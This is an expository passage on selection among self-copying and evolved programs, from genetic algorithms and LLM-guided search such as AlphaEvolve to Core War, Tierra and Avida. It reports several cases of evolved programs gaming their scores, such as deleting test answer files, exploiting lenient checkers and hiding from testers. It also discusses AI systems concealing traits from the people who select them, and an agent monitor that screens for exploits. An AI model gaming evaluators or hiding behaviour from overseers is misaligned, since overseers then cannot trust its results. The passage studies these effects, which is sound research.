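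Overuse alone isn't evidence of selection among copies. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and it deforested the new environments researchers put it in. Training had reinforced a habit that worked where the agent learned it, much as selection preserves a trait that worked for earlier copies.

### Waiting, bargaining and hiding

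A planner can leave a resource alone until a rival weakens, offer to share it, or conceal how much it is using. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI agent that understands how people choose among AI systems and hides the traits that would count against it. They point out that the agent has a reason to hide these traits only if it is already selfish, so the hiding can't explain how it became selfish.

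Selection can produce concealment that looks planned. If operators delete programs that use a lot of processor time during working hours, variants that copy themselves at night will spread. This happens only if such variants already exist and operators delete their rivals, whereas a program that plans could start hiding before anyone had deleted anything. Concealment is therefore weak evidence of planning in a population with a long history of deletions. Concealment from a kind of inspection that no earlier copy had faced would be stronger evidence, although a trait selected for some other reason might happen to evade that inspection too.

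### Crystals, a full disk and two thermostats

Two salt crystals growing in one dish draw dissolved salt from the same solution. Each lowers the concentration around the other and slows its growth, which resembles exploitation competition. But the crystals don't copy themselves, so neither has a fitness for the other to lower. Suppose instead that crystals broke and the pieces started new crystals with the same structure. Two forms that differed in how easily they broke would then leave different numbers of descendants and compete as replicators, without any code. They still couldn't evolve far, because the structure of a crystal allows few heritable differences.

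A faulty program that writes the same error message to a log file forever will fill a disk and stop other programs from saving their work. It harms them by using up limited disk space, but it doesn't need the space itself, since it makes no copies of its own code however large the disk is. Ecologists call a relation amensalism when one party loses and the other neither gains nor loses. If the program wrote working copies of itself instead, filling the disk would be competition, and a variant that filled it faster would have the advantage.

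Two thermostats can also work against each other. If one turns on a heater below 22 °C and the other turns on an air conditioner above 18 °C, both machines will run at any temperature in between. The settings conflict, but neither machine uses up anything the other needs. If both ran on a generator too small for the two, they would compete for power in the sense that each kept the other from reaching its setting, but there would still be no copies and no selection. A thermostat's setting is much more like a goal than anything in A, although A competes as a replicator and the thermostats don't.

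### The objection that these are only metaphors

Someone could object that A doesn't compete, because competing involves trying to win, and that calling a program "selfish" makes the same mistake more plainly. The philosopher Mary Midgley raised this objection against Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*. In *Gene-juggling*, she wrote that genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, "any more than atoms can be jealous, elephants abstract ...". She was concerned about the conclusions people drew from such language. She thought the philosopher J. L. Mackie had welcomed Dawkins's book as biological support for egoism, although it gave him none.

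Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that he had defined "selfish" for a technical purpose. He argued that a gene or even an oak tree can be selfish under a suitable definition, and that critics may dislike his definition but can't substitute their own and then call his claim nonsense. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* quotes the definition from *The Selfish Gene*, under which selfish behavior raises one's own chances of survival at the expense of another's. Dawkins called his definitions in that book "behavioural, not subjective".

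His reply justifies the vocabulary. Whether A is selfish in this sense depends on what happens to copies of A and B, which anyone can count. "Competition" is even easier to justify, since ecologists already use it for plants. But a definition can't show that a program has motives, or that it would act selfishly in the ordinary sense if circumstances changed. Boudry and Friederich note that "selfish" genes can produce altruistic individuals, because the gene's-eye view concerns how a gene's effects help the gene itself spread, regardless of what they do for the body that carries it.

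They also doubt that the gene's-eye view explains much when a person does the selecting. Knowing that breeders find floppy ears cute is enough to explain why cocker spaniels have them, without describing the spaniels' genes as manipulating breeders. The view is more informative in the ecosystem setting, where no breeder's preferences explain which variants spread.

Readers can easily confuse the technical meaning of "selfish" with the ordinary one. Hendrycks states that an AI system can be selfish in his sense without any conscious selfish intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless as behaving selfishly, even if it is unaware of what a human is. Showing that a system is selfish in this sense doesn't show that it would resist being switched off.

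Dennett defended goal language differently, arguing that we may treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behavior. He called this the intentional stance. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, contrasts it with the design stance, in which we predict a computer's behavior from the functions its makers intended, and notes that Dennett sometimes applied the intentional stance even to a thermostat.

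*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test: whether saying that something has wants adds anything to a mechanical explanation of its behavior. An animal passes because it seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different sensations, and "it wants food" picks out a pattern that no single chemical explanation covers. A thermostat fails because one mechanism, which compares the temperature with a setting, accounts for everything it does. Program A also fails, and treating it as an agent leads to wrong predictions. A program that wanted more memory and knew where its copies were would avoid overwriting them, but when copies of A fill 90% of a memory where they can overwrite one another, nine in ten new copies land on existing ones.

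*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, given what we know about it, rather than whether it is one. That suits software, since a chess program or a language-model agent can pass tests that A fails. But treating a system as an agent can yield correct predictions even if the system has no model of its surroundings, because selection can produce behavior that looks purposeful without one. After many rounds of deletions, for example, assuming that the programs are hiding from the operators might help predict where the survivors will turn up. The same approach would wrongly predict that the programs cut back on their use of the shared pool of credit before round 8.

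## Genetic algorithms: selection by a score that a person wrote

A genetic algorithm solves a problem by breeding candidate solutions inside a computer. The programmer decides how to write a candidate down, for instance as a string of bits or as a small program, and supplies a fitness function that gives each candidate a score. The computer then works through these steps:

1. Create a population of random candidates.
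2. Score each one with the fitness function.
3. Select parents, favoring those with higher scores.
4. Join pieces of two parents to make each child, which is called recombination.
5. Change a few parts of the children at random, which is mutation.
6. Replace the old population with the children and go back to step 2.

The loop stops when a score is high enough or time runs out. The candidates are replicators even though the computer does the copying.

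### One round by hand

Suppose the task is to find an eight-bit string with as many ones as possible. The fitness function counts the ones, and the population has four strings.

| String | Score | Chance of being picked in each draw | Expected picks in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00110010 | 3 | 21.4% | 0.86 |
| 11100100 | 4 | 28.6% | 1.14 |
| 01001111 | 5 | 35.7% | 1.43 |
| 10000001 | 2 | 14.3% | 0.57 |

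The scores add up to 14 and average 3.5. The computer draws parents in proportion to score, so the string with five ones has a 5 in 14 chance each time. The expected score of a parent is (3 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 5 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 14 = 54/14, or about 3.86. The gain of 0.36 is the variance of the scores, 1.25, divided by their mean, as follows from the Price equation. No new string exists yet, so the average has risen only because the computer picks higher-scoring strings more often.

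Four draws might pair the string scoring 4 first with the string scoring 5 and then with the string scoring 3. The computer cuts both strings in a pair at the same random point and swaps their ends. If it cuts the first pair in the middle, the children are 11101111 and 01000100, which score 7 and 2. If it cuts the second pair after two bits, the children are 11110010 and 00100100, which score 5 and 2.

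Swapping ends moves ones between strings without adding any, so the children average 4, as their parents did. But these cuts happened to spread the scores out, which raised the variance to 4.5 and the expected score of the next round's parents to 5.125.

Mutation matters because the other steps can remove a useful bit from the whole population. Only one of the four children, 11110010, has a one in the fourth position. The next four draws have a 22% chance of all missing that child, and after that recombination could not produce 11111111. A random flip could put a one back in that position. But mutation is also more likely to do harm as the strings improve, since seven of the eight possible flips to 11101111 lower its score.

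### What the programmer designs

The programmer chose the encoding, the fitness function, the population size, the mutation rate and the rule for drawing parents. Small changes to these choices can almost stop selection. For example, adding 100 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the parents' expected advantage over the average score from 0.36 to 0.012. Many programmers avoid this problem by selecting parents by rank.

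Nobody wrote 11101111, though in this example the programmer could have typed the best answer directly. The method is useful when people can recognize a good solution but don't know how to construct one, such as a gait for a legged robot.

Selection in a genetic algorithm needs intelligence in one place, because a person has to write the criterion. Applying the criterion takes only counting and random draws. The bit strings do nothing, and they need no understanding of the criterion or how it is applied.

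### High scores that missed the purpose

A fitness function rewards whatever scores well under the rule its author wrote, even if the author wanted something else. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes about surprising results from 90 submissions. Because they picked the stories for being surprising, the collection can't show how often such results occur. They think a mismatch between score and purpose is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises researchers.

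In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to move across the ground, so he scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for a short time, so Sims had to let each one settle before he began measuring.

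Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. The new winners had heavy blocks on top of a long pole, and instead of jumping they toppled headfirst, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

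GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, and the test then gave every program in the population a perfect score, so selection could no longer favor working programs over broken ones.

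In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking an aircraft as it landed on a carrier. Low mechanical stress earned a high score. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. The programs were applying forces so large that the number overflowed the space for storing it and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress, although the real force would have destroyed the aircraft.

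None of the variants that seemed to cheat had any model of the score or of what the researcher wanted. Falling over takes less machinery than walking, so mutation is likely to produce it sooner, and the fitness function did not distinguish between them. Digital organisms that stopped copying themselves while a researcher was testing them also had no such model, even though their behavior looks more like deceit.

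### Language models as the source of changes

In a traditional genetic algorithm, mutation alters a program without regard to what the altered part does. Several recent systems use a language model for this step instead. One of the best known is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It keeps a database of programs, puts some of the better ones into a prompt, and asks Gemini models for modified versions. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the database determines which programs go into later prompts. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, identify the model as the source of variation and the evaluator, which the user usually supplies, as the fitness function. A person also supplies task instructions and a starting program (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

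Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, equaled it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have reached any one of these results in a few months, but that his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each.

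The evolved programs were usually search procedures rather than solutions. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and was scored on the quality of the best one it found. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model could therefore lead to millions of trials that each took little compute.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies a similar method to a number that measures how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Each variant ran for about five hours on one graphics processor and produced an upper bound on that number. Results were better when each program started from its parent's best solution, and so inherited its parent's findings as well as its code. The researchers then recalculated the bound in exact arithmetic, which guards against the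 kind of numerical error that gave Feldt's braking programs their perfect scores.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's account of its own product, says that the company now regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips. It also says the system took two days to find better rules for managing a processor's fast memory, a kind of work that had previously taken months.

### What an informed change adds

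Suppose a program would improve if three instructions changed together, but any one or two of the changes alone would break it. If blind mutation makes each change in one copy out of 1,000, all three appear together in one copy out of a billion. Selection can't accumulate the changes one at a time, because it removes copies that have only one or two of them. A language model that infers the code's purpose may write all three at once.

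The bit strings illustrate this advantage. Suppose mutation changes exactly one bit in every child. If it picks the bit at random, the average score of the first round's children rises by about 0.04. An informed editor that always turned a zero into a one would raise the average by 1. Once every string had seven ones, a random change would lower the score by 0.75 on average, while the informed editor would still raise it by 1.

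In the Price equation, random and informed changes differ only in the transmission term. Selection contributes 0.36 in the first round in both cases. The computer draws parents by score, regardless of whether a high-scoring string came from a guess or from careful reasoning. Selection therefore stays the same when a language model takes over mutation.

The informed editor would also reach eight ones without selection. The better the proposals are, the less selection may have to contribute, and these systems' high scores don't show how much each contributed. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, using records of 121 runs from four systems. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only the numerical constants, with a standard method and 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared,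 the tuned program equaled or beat the final score of the whole run. Much of the later rounds' improvement was therefore possible without further evolution.

Informed changes can also be wasteful. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had already deleted, usually only a few rounds earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 steps that had set a new best score and gave a model each step's original prompt ten times. The model almost never reproduced the original program, but its new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score. The gain seems to have come less from one lucky edit than from the model's general ability and the earlier programs that selection had put in the prompt, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two.

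A stronger model doesn't always improve the search. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model costing 15 to 30 times as much, so using the cheap model cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

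Information from people made a large difference too. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest sets of points with a certain geometric property, and its first results were much larger than the smallest known. They then ran it again with a hint that blind mutation could not have used. They told it that sets of a certain smaller size existed, but not how to build them, and it found sets of that size.

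*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts more intelligence into the variation step. A language-model agent designs and runs experiments on a candidate program before submitting a new version for scoring. On two design tasks, with three different models, the system produced better programs with these experiments than without them. The agent tries to find out what a change will do before committing to it, which is close to choosing actions by their predicted results, but the programs it edits don't need this ability.

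### Informed changes and the same loopholes

When a language model replaces blind mutation, programs can still score well without doing what the person who wrote the score intended. *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the work on the 67 problems, describes a search for polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The first version of the checking code accepted approximately equal distances, and AlphaEvolve was very good at finding configurations that exploited this sort of leniency.

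*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a case that closely resembles GenProg's empty list. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read, and the researchers were evolving rules for choosing which results to keep when space is limited. One evolved program returned the entire list in a different order. The evaluator never checked whether the list fit the limit, so the program got credit even though it had not selected anything. The researchers added the check, corrected the code and ran the test again.

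The problem seems to get worse when models have more freedom to make changes. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that loopholes became more frequent and more subtle when models could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits.

Selection can amplify the harm from a single false score. If a bug had given the weakest of the four bit strings a score of 100, that string would have supplied 89% of the parents in the next round. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper that tries to prevent this. After a program passes its evaluation, a separate AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. Programs that fail this inspection can't become parents. Selection in Vesper therefore relies on the agent's intelligence as well as that of the person who wrote the score.

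### Evolving programs for Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a ring of cells, typically 8,000, each holding one instruction. The warriors take turns executing instructions, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior with a single process dies if it tries to execute a cell containing only data, so a common tactic is to scatter such cells through memory. Other warriors search for opponents before attacking, or copy themselves to many places so they are hard to kill.

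In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors using a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to generate the changes. The total number of points in their fitness function equals the number of warriors. These points are spread evenly over the length of the battle, and the surviving warriors share them equally at each moment. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. The score therefore rewards both staying alive and eliminating rivals early.

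Warriors that the model wrote without any evolution defeated an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents. Together, the warriors from eight attempts defeated 22.1%. The researchers then ran a separate search against each human warrior, each with 1,000 rounds of change and scoring, and the specialists from these searches together defeated 89.1%. This comparison favors evolution, because evolution had hundreds of thousands of attempts and the model alone had eight. On average, a specialist could defeat or tie only 27.9% of the human warriors.

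To get more versatile warriors, Kumar and colleagues required each new one to do well against all the previous winners at once. Over successive rounds, the warriors did better against programs written by people that they had never faced, and one eventually defeated about 80% of them. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not become more similar. When each warrior faced only the latest winner, the runs produced many more cycles in which one warrior beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first, much like the rotation among Morris's species in *Darwin*.

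Programmers had evolved warriors by blind mutation before, but most of those methods worked only in small memories. Kumar and colleagues explain that, because warriors are so brittle, prior knowledge of what working code looks like makes the search much faster. The language model supplied that knowledge but did not choose the winners. The search sorted warriors into behavioral types by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and it kept the best warrior of each type. A new warrior had to outscore only the current best of its own type. This rule preserves variety, and the results were clearly worse without it.

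In these experiments, a warrior may copy itself many times during a battle, but those copies disappear when the battle ends. Outside the battle, the search program keeps warriors and passes them to the language model according to their scores. A warrior could fill the whole memory with copies of itself and still leave no descendants if another warrior of its type had a higher score.

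## Programs that compete with no score to satisfy: Tierra and Avida

Tierra has no program that scores the others and decides which will have descendants, as the search program did for Core War warriors. A program succeeds by filling Tierra's memory with copies of itself, and no other standard applies. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, designed Tierra in 1989 because he was dissatisfied with simulations where the simulator does the copying and a designer fixes the selection criteria in advance. He argued in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that such selection could never be as creative as natural selection. He thought programs that copy themselves would come to exploit one another in ways no designer would think of.

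### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual computer, meaning software that imitates a machine. Its programs use a language that no real machine runs, so they can't spread beyond it. In most of Ray's early runs, the memory held about 60,000 instructions, and every program had its own virtual processor. A program needs processor time and memory to copy itself. Ray compared processor time to the energy that living things get from the sun, and memory to the space they occupy.

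The operating system cycles through the programs, letting each one execute a few instructions per turn. If every turn is the same length, shorter programs finish copying themselves sooner, so selection favors them. Ray could remove this bias by making the length of a turn proportional to the size of the program.

Without deletions, the memory would fill up and copying would stop. Once programs occupy about 80% of it, the operating system starts deleting them from the top of a queue, which new programs join at the bottom. A program that makes an error moves up one place, unless the program above it has made more errors, and a program that succeeds at either of two difficult instructions can move down one. The operating system therefore deletes mostly old and faulty programs. The rule doesn't depend on how many copies a program has made or what the program is for.

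Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, pointed out that the designer generally has to add both deaths and copying errors, because neither would occur by itself on a real computer. Tierra flips a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so between 3% and 8% of the copies of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error. The processors are also slightly unreliable, so an instruction that should add one to a number occasionally adds two or nothing.

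Such errors would be of little use if nearly all of them stopped a program from running, as they do in ordinary machine code. To make programs less brittle, Ray limited the language to 32 instructions and gave every five-bit pattern a meaning, so flipping a bit always turns one valid instruction into another. By comparison, some versions of Core War's language have about 100 billion instructions, if those containing different numbers are counted separately.

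Ray's other change was addressing by template. In ordinary code, a jump instruction usually contains the exact address where execution should continue, and that address becomes wrong if the code there moves. A jump in Tierra instead has a short pattern after it, made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, 0 and 1. The system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern (1110 for 0001) and continues execution from there. The jump still works if the code around it moves or changes length. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which bind to each other by matching shapes, without using addresses.

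Programs in Tierra can write only to their own memory and to the space they have claimed for a copy, but they can read and run any code within reach. A search for a template can therefore end inside a neighboring program.

### From the ancestor to the cheaters

Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, which only copied itself. It found the templates marking its two ends and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then allocated a block of memory of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy as a separate program. The first copy took 839 executed instructions and each later one took 813, because the ancestor measured itself only once. After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, the memory held around 375 programs.

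A single mutation can then produce a parasite. The ancestor's copying code starts with the template 1100, and the ancestor ends with the template 1110. If one particular bit flips, the 1100 becomes 1110, and the program measures its length only up to the start of its copying code. It then produces a daughter of 45 instructions that has no copying code.

This daughter can't reproduce alone, but when it is next to an ancestor, its search for 1100 ends in the ancestor's copying code. That code copies the program whose location and length are stored in the processor running it. Here that is the daughter's processor, so the code copies the daughter and then returns control to it. Ray found that such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

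The parasite spreads because it is short. The copying code executes 10 instructions for each one it copies, so a parasite executes about 460 instructions to make a copy, compared with 813 for the ancestor. With turns of equal length, it can make seven copies while the ancestor makes four. It harms the ancestor only indirectly, by being a faster competitor.

The parasite's advantage disappears when hosts are scarce. Ray generally limited the search for a template to 200–400 instructions, so a parasite with no host nearby finds no copying code. Each failed search counts as an error and moves the parasite up the deletion queue. The parasites die off, the hosts recover and the cycle repeats, although neither type contains code that tracks the other's numbers.

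Later, hosts of 79 instructions were the most common for long periods, and parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray tested one of these hosts by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two copies of it. The parasite multiplied a little and soon died out, whereas beside the ancestor it persisted indefinitely. He didn't say how the resistance worked. A resistant host presumably gains by having fewer fast competitors, although any other host nearby would share the benefit.

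Parasites of 51 instructions sometimes overcame the host's resistance. One that succeeded had seven instructions of unknown origin where the 45-instruction parasite had one. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction types against the resistant host, and all failed. No program had to work out a way around the defense, because one of the 15 types happened to have one.

Another new type exploited the parasites. It had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's, and Ray called it a hyperparasite. After its copying code runs, execution jumps into the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop rather than returning to the program that called the code. The loop measures the hyperparasite again after every copy and records the result in whichever processor is running the code. Once a parasite's processor has gone through this loop, it copies the hyperparasite from then on. Judging by the ancestor,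 the extra measuring adds about 26 instructions per copy, or 3%, which is little compared with the gain from a captured processor. The hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction.

This left a memory full of close relatives, so most programs had a nearly identical neighbor. Programs of 61 instructions, 24% shorter than the ancestor, then took over, although they could copy themselves only in groups. They were shorter partly because their templates had shrunk from four instructions to three. Only eight different templates are possible at that length, so some had to serve two purposes. When one of these programs jumps back to measure itself, it lands at the end of the similar program just before it in memory, and execution continues from there into the right place. This fails if the preceding program is of a different kind, which is rare in a uniform population.

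Eventually, programs of only 27 instructions, which Ray called cheaters, appeared between these cooperating neighbors. When execution passed from one neighbor to the next, it entered the cheater's code, which replaced the recorded location and length with the cheater's own.

The sequence from parasites to cheaters took about a billion executed instructions. At each stage, an error changed where a search ended or what a processor had recorded, and the change spread because it led to more copies given the other programs then in memory. Ray wrote, figuratively, that the programs "invent their own fitness functions". The implicit fitness of a trait did change as the population changed. For example, a defense against parasites became useful only after parasites appeared, as did a jump that depends on a neighbor once the neighbors were alike.

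Parasites also affected which other programs survived. Ray turned off mutation and put hosts of 20 different lengths in memory. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the test with a parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

In a separate run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop. Human programmers use this technique, called loop unrolling, to reduce the time spent on checking and jumping back. The program also claimed 72 memory locations for each copy, although it was only 36 instructions long. In that run, the length of a program's turn depended on how much memory it had claimed, so the empty space doubled its processor time. Programs evolved by genetic algorithms have benefited from the same kind of loophole in their scoring, but this one was in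 the rule for dividing processor time.

### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

Tierra's programs had little to do except copy themselves and exploit one another. Chris Adami, a physicist who learned of Ray's work after arriving at Caltech in 1992, developed Avida because he wanted a more controllable system for experiments. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* describes it as the most widely used software in the field. In *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), Adami said the most important difference from Tierra was that Avida could reward programs for performing computations.

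The reward is extra processor time. A person writes the list of rewards, which brings Avida closer to a genetic algorithm. But the programs still have to copy themselves, so one that earns a large reward and copies itself inefficiently can lose to one that earns less.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution could produce a function that needs many instructions working together. Each population occupied a grid with room for 3,600 programs. A new copy landed at random in its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it and replaced the program there. The hand-written ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each new copy gained an average of 0.225 mutations.

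The researchers rewarded nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU multiplied a program's supply of processor time by 32, while the two easiest functions each doubled it. A program could earn each reward only once in its lifetime. No single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the easiest function.

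| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions earned a reward. Selection did not preserve any of the partial steps. Blind mutation faces the same difficulty when three changes are useful only together. Rewards for simpler functions made the intermediate programs successful enough to spread, and later mutations could then build on them.

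No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The researchers omitted the rewards for one or two simpler functions in 36 different combinations, and in each case at least one of the ten populations evolved EQU. The routes also varied in length. In the 23 successful populations, the line of descent from the ancestor to the first program that performed EQU included between 51 and 721 generations in which the program changed.

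Because Avida can record every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace one of these lineages step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th change, in a program of 60 instructions. They disabled those instructions one at a time and found that 35 were needed for EQU. Of those 35, 22 also contributed to simpler functions.

The mutation just before EQU destroyed one of the program's simple functions and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that exact code. Yet when the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. The damaged line happened to last long enough for the second mutation to occur, whereas an intelligent programmer might accept a temporary loss because it makes a later improvement possible. The same thing happened in three of the 23 populations.

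### Whether the designers put the results in

In O'Neill's article, the biologist Francisco Ayala objected to digital evolution on the grounds that computers "can give you only what you put in". People did put a great deal into both systems: they wrote the first copier, the language, the source of mutations and the rule for removing programs. In Avida, they also wrote the list of rewards.

The ban on overwriting other programs was another such decision. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) calls it critical because it allowed evolution to continue for long periods, unlike in Core War, which has no such ban. The mutation rate also had to be suitable. When Ray set it high enough to affect half or more of the programs in each generation, the whole population often died out.

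Tierra and Avida provide no evidence that an evolving world can exist without a designer, so the objection succeeds on that question. Lenski told O'Neill that the 2003 study didn't address the origin of life or whether the universe was designed to allow complex organisms. Testing whether a first copier can arise from random code requires a different kind of experiment.

The objection is much weaker if it means that the designers supplied the results. Ray decided that programs could run each other's code, and he expected the operating system to determine whether relations such as parasitism were possible. He therefore designed a world in which parasites could exist, but he did not write a parasite, and the ancestor contained only what it needed to copy itself. He learned how the parasites and hyperparasites worked by taking them apart afterward. He couldn't explain some features, including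 the resistance of the 79-instruction hosts, so it would be odd to credit him with designing them.

Repeated runs also show that Avida's rules made EQU possible and rewarded it, but didn't determine whether it would evolve or how it would work. The 50 populations in which every function earned a reward had the same ancestor and the same rules, and differed only in the sequence of random numbers. Fewer than half evolved EQU, and the programs that first performed it needed between 17 and 43 instructions to do so.

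The experiment that rewarded only EQU is the most informative on this point. It kept the designers' ancestor, language, deletion rule and largest reward, but EQU never evolved. A large reward for the desired result was not enough, but the experiment also shows how much depended on the rest of the reward list.

Lenski and colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that they had tested this by removing the rewards for them. That is a good answer in a test of Darwin's explanation of complex organs, but it is less useful for predicting what unsupervised software would do, because an ordinary computer network may not reward the steps toward a given ability.

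In a later experiment, reported in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed much of this help by giving Avida programs no greater reward for harder functions. A program needed to perform only one function, of any difficulty, to obtain resources. The researchers added parasites to half of the populations. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

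A host could escape infection by switching to a function that the local parasites didn't perform. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including those of earlier hosts, so a host usually needed a new function, and most of the unused ones were harder. If the parasites had lost their old functions whenever they gained new ones, hosts could have switched back and forth between a few easy functions.

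To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues ran a version that kept only a single host or parasite mutant at each step, which removed most of the parasites' advantage from performing many functions. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites. The researchers still wrote the rule for infection, so this experiment doesn't eliminate design either. But it shows that other programs in the population can create pressure toward harder functions even if no list of rewards does.

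Programs evolved in the first language Ray designed, so he had no comparison to show which of its features mattered. Three more languages followed in 1992, and programs evolved differently, and to different degrees, in each of the four. In 1995 Ray wrote that it was still unknown how a language's features affect its ability to support evolution.

### Why innovation levels off

Ray described Tierra as showing open-ended evolution, which *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) explains as the creative production of ongoing novelty, but his results suggested limits. Under selection for short programs, the programs in each run eventually stopped getting shorter, however long the run continued. The shortest program he found had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, a 5.75-fold improvement on the ancestor's first copy. Other runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions. Shorter programs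 were possible, but apparently no easy series of changes led those populations to one.

When each program's turn was proportional in length to its size, programs of 80 to 90 instructions predominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million executed instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. Ray never saw these populations shift to substantially larger or smaller programs after that.

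A longer program isn't necessarily more complex, since much of its code may do nothing. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish therefore measured how much of a program's code affected its behavior, judged by letting pairs of programs interact. Over a Tierra run of six billion instructions, programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but he found no sign of increasing complexity. The ancestor had 62 positions that affected its behavior, while a 38-instruction type that first appeared after 5.1 billion instructions had only 21. Standish allowed that real complexity might take longer to build up.

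Standish wrote that Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of programs at first but "ultimately peter out". The usual explanation, he reported, is that populations adapt quickly to a fairly simple environment and exhaust what it offers. A result from Avida supports this, because complexity rose when Adami's group gave the programs a series of computations to attempt. In that case, continued innovation depended on people making the environment richer. The rule against overwriting may be another cause. It keeps programs intact, but *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* notes that it also isolates them and restricts how they can interact.

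*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the same pattern, a burst of adaptation followed by stagnation, as still typical of artificial evolution. It proposes, but does not show, that populations in which some units live on the outputs of others might avoid stagnation.

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that researchers have not fully agreed on a definition of open-ended evolution, and that some of the available measurements make sense only in Avida. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) distinguishes exploratory open-endedness, which keeps producing new forms within an existing range of possibilities, from expansive and transformational open-endedness, which extend that range. Taylor considers the latter two more interesting and argues that they have their own requirements,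 such as several domains of behavior and ways for a change in one domain to affect another.

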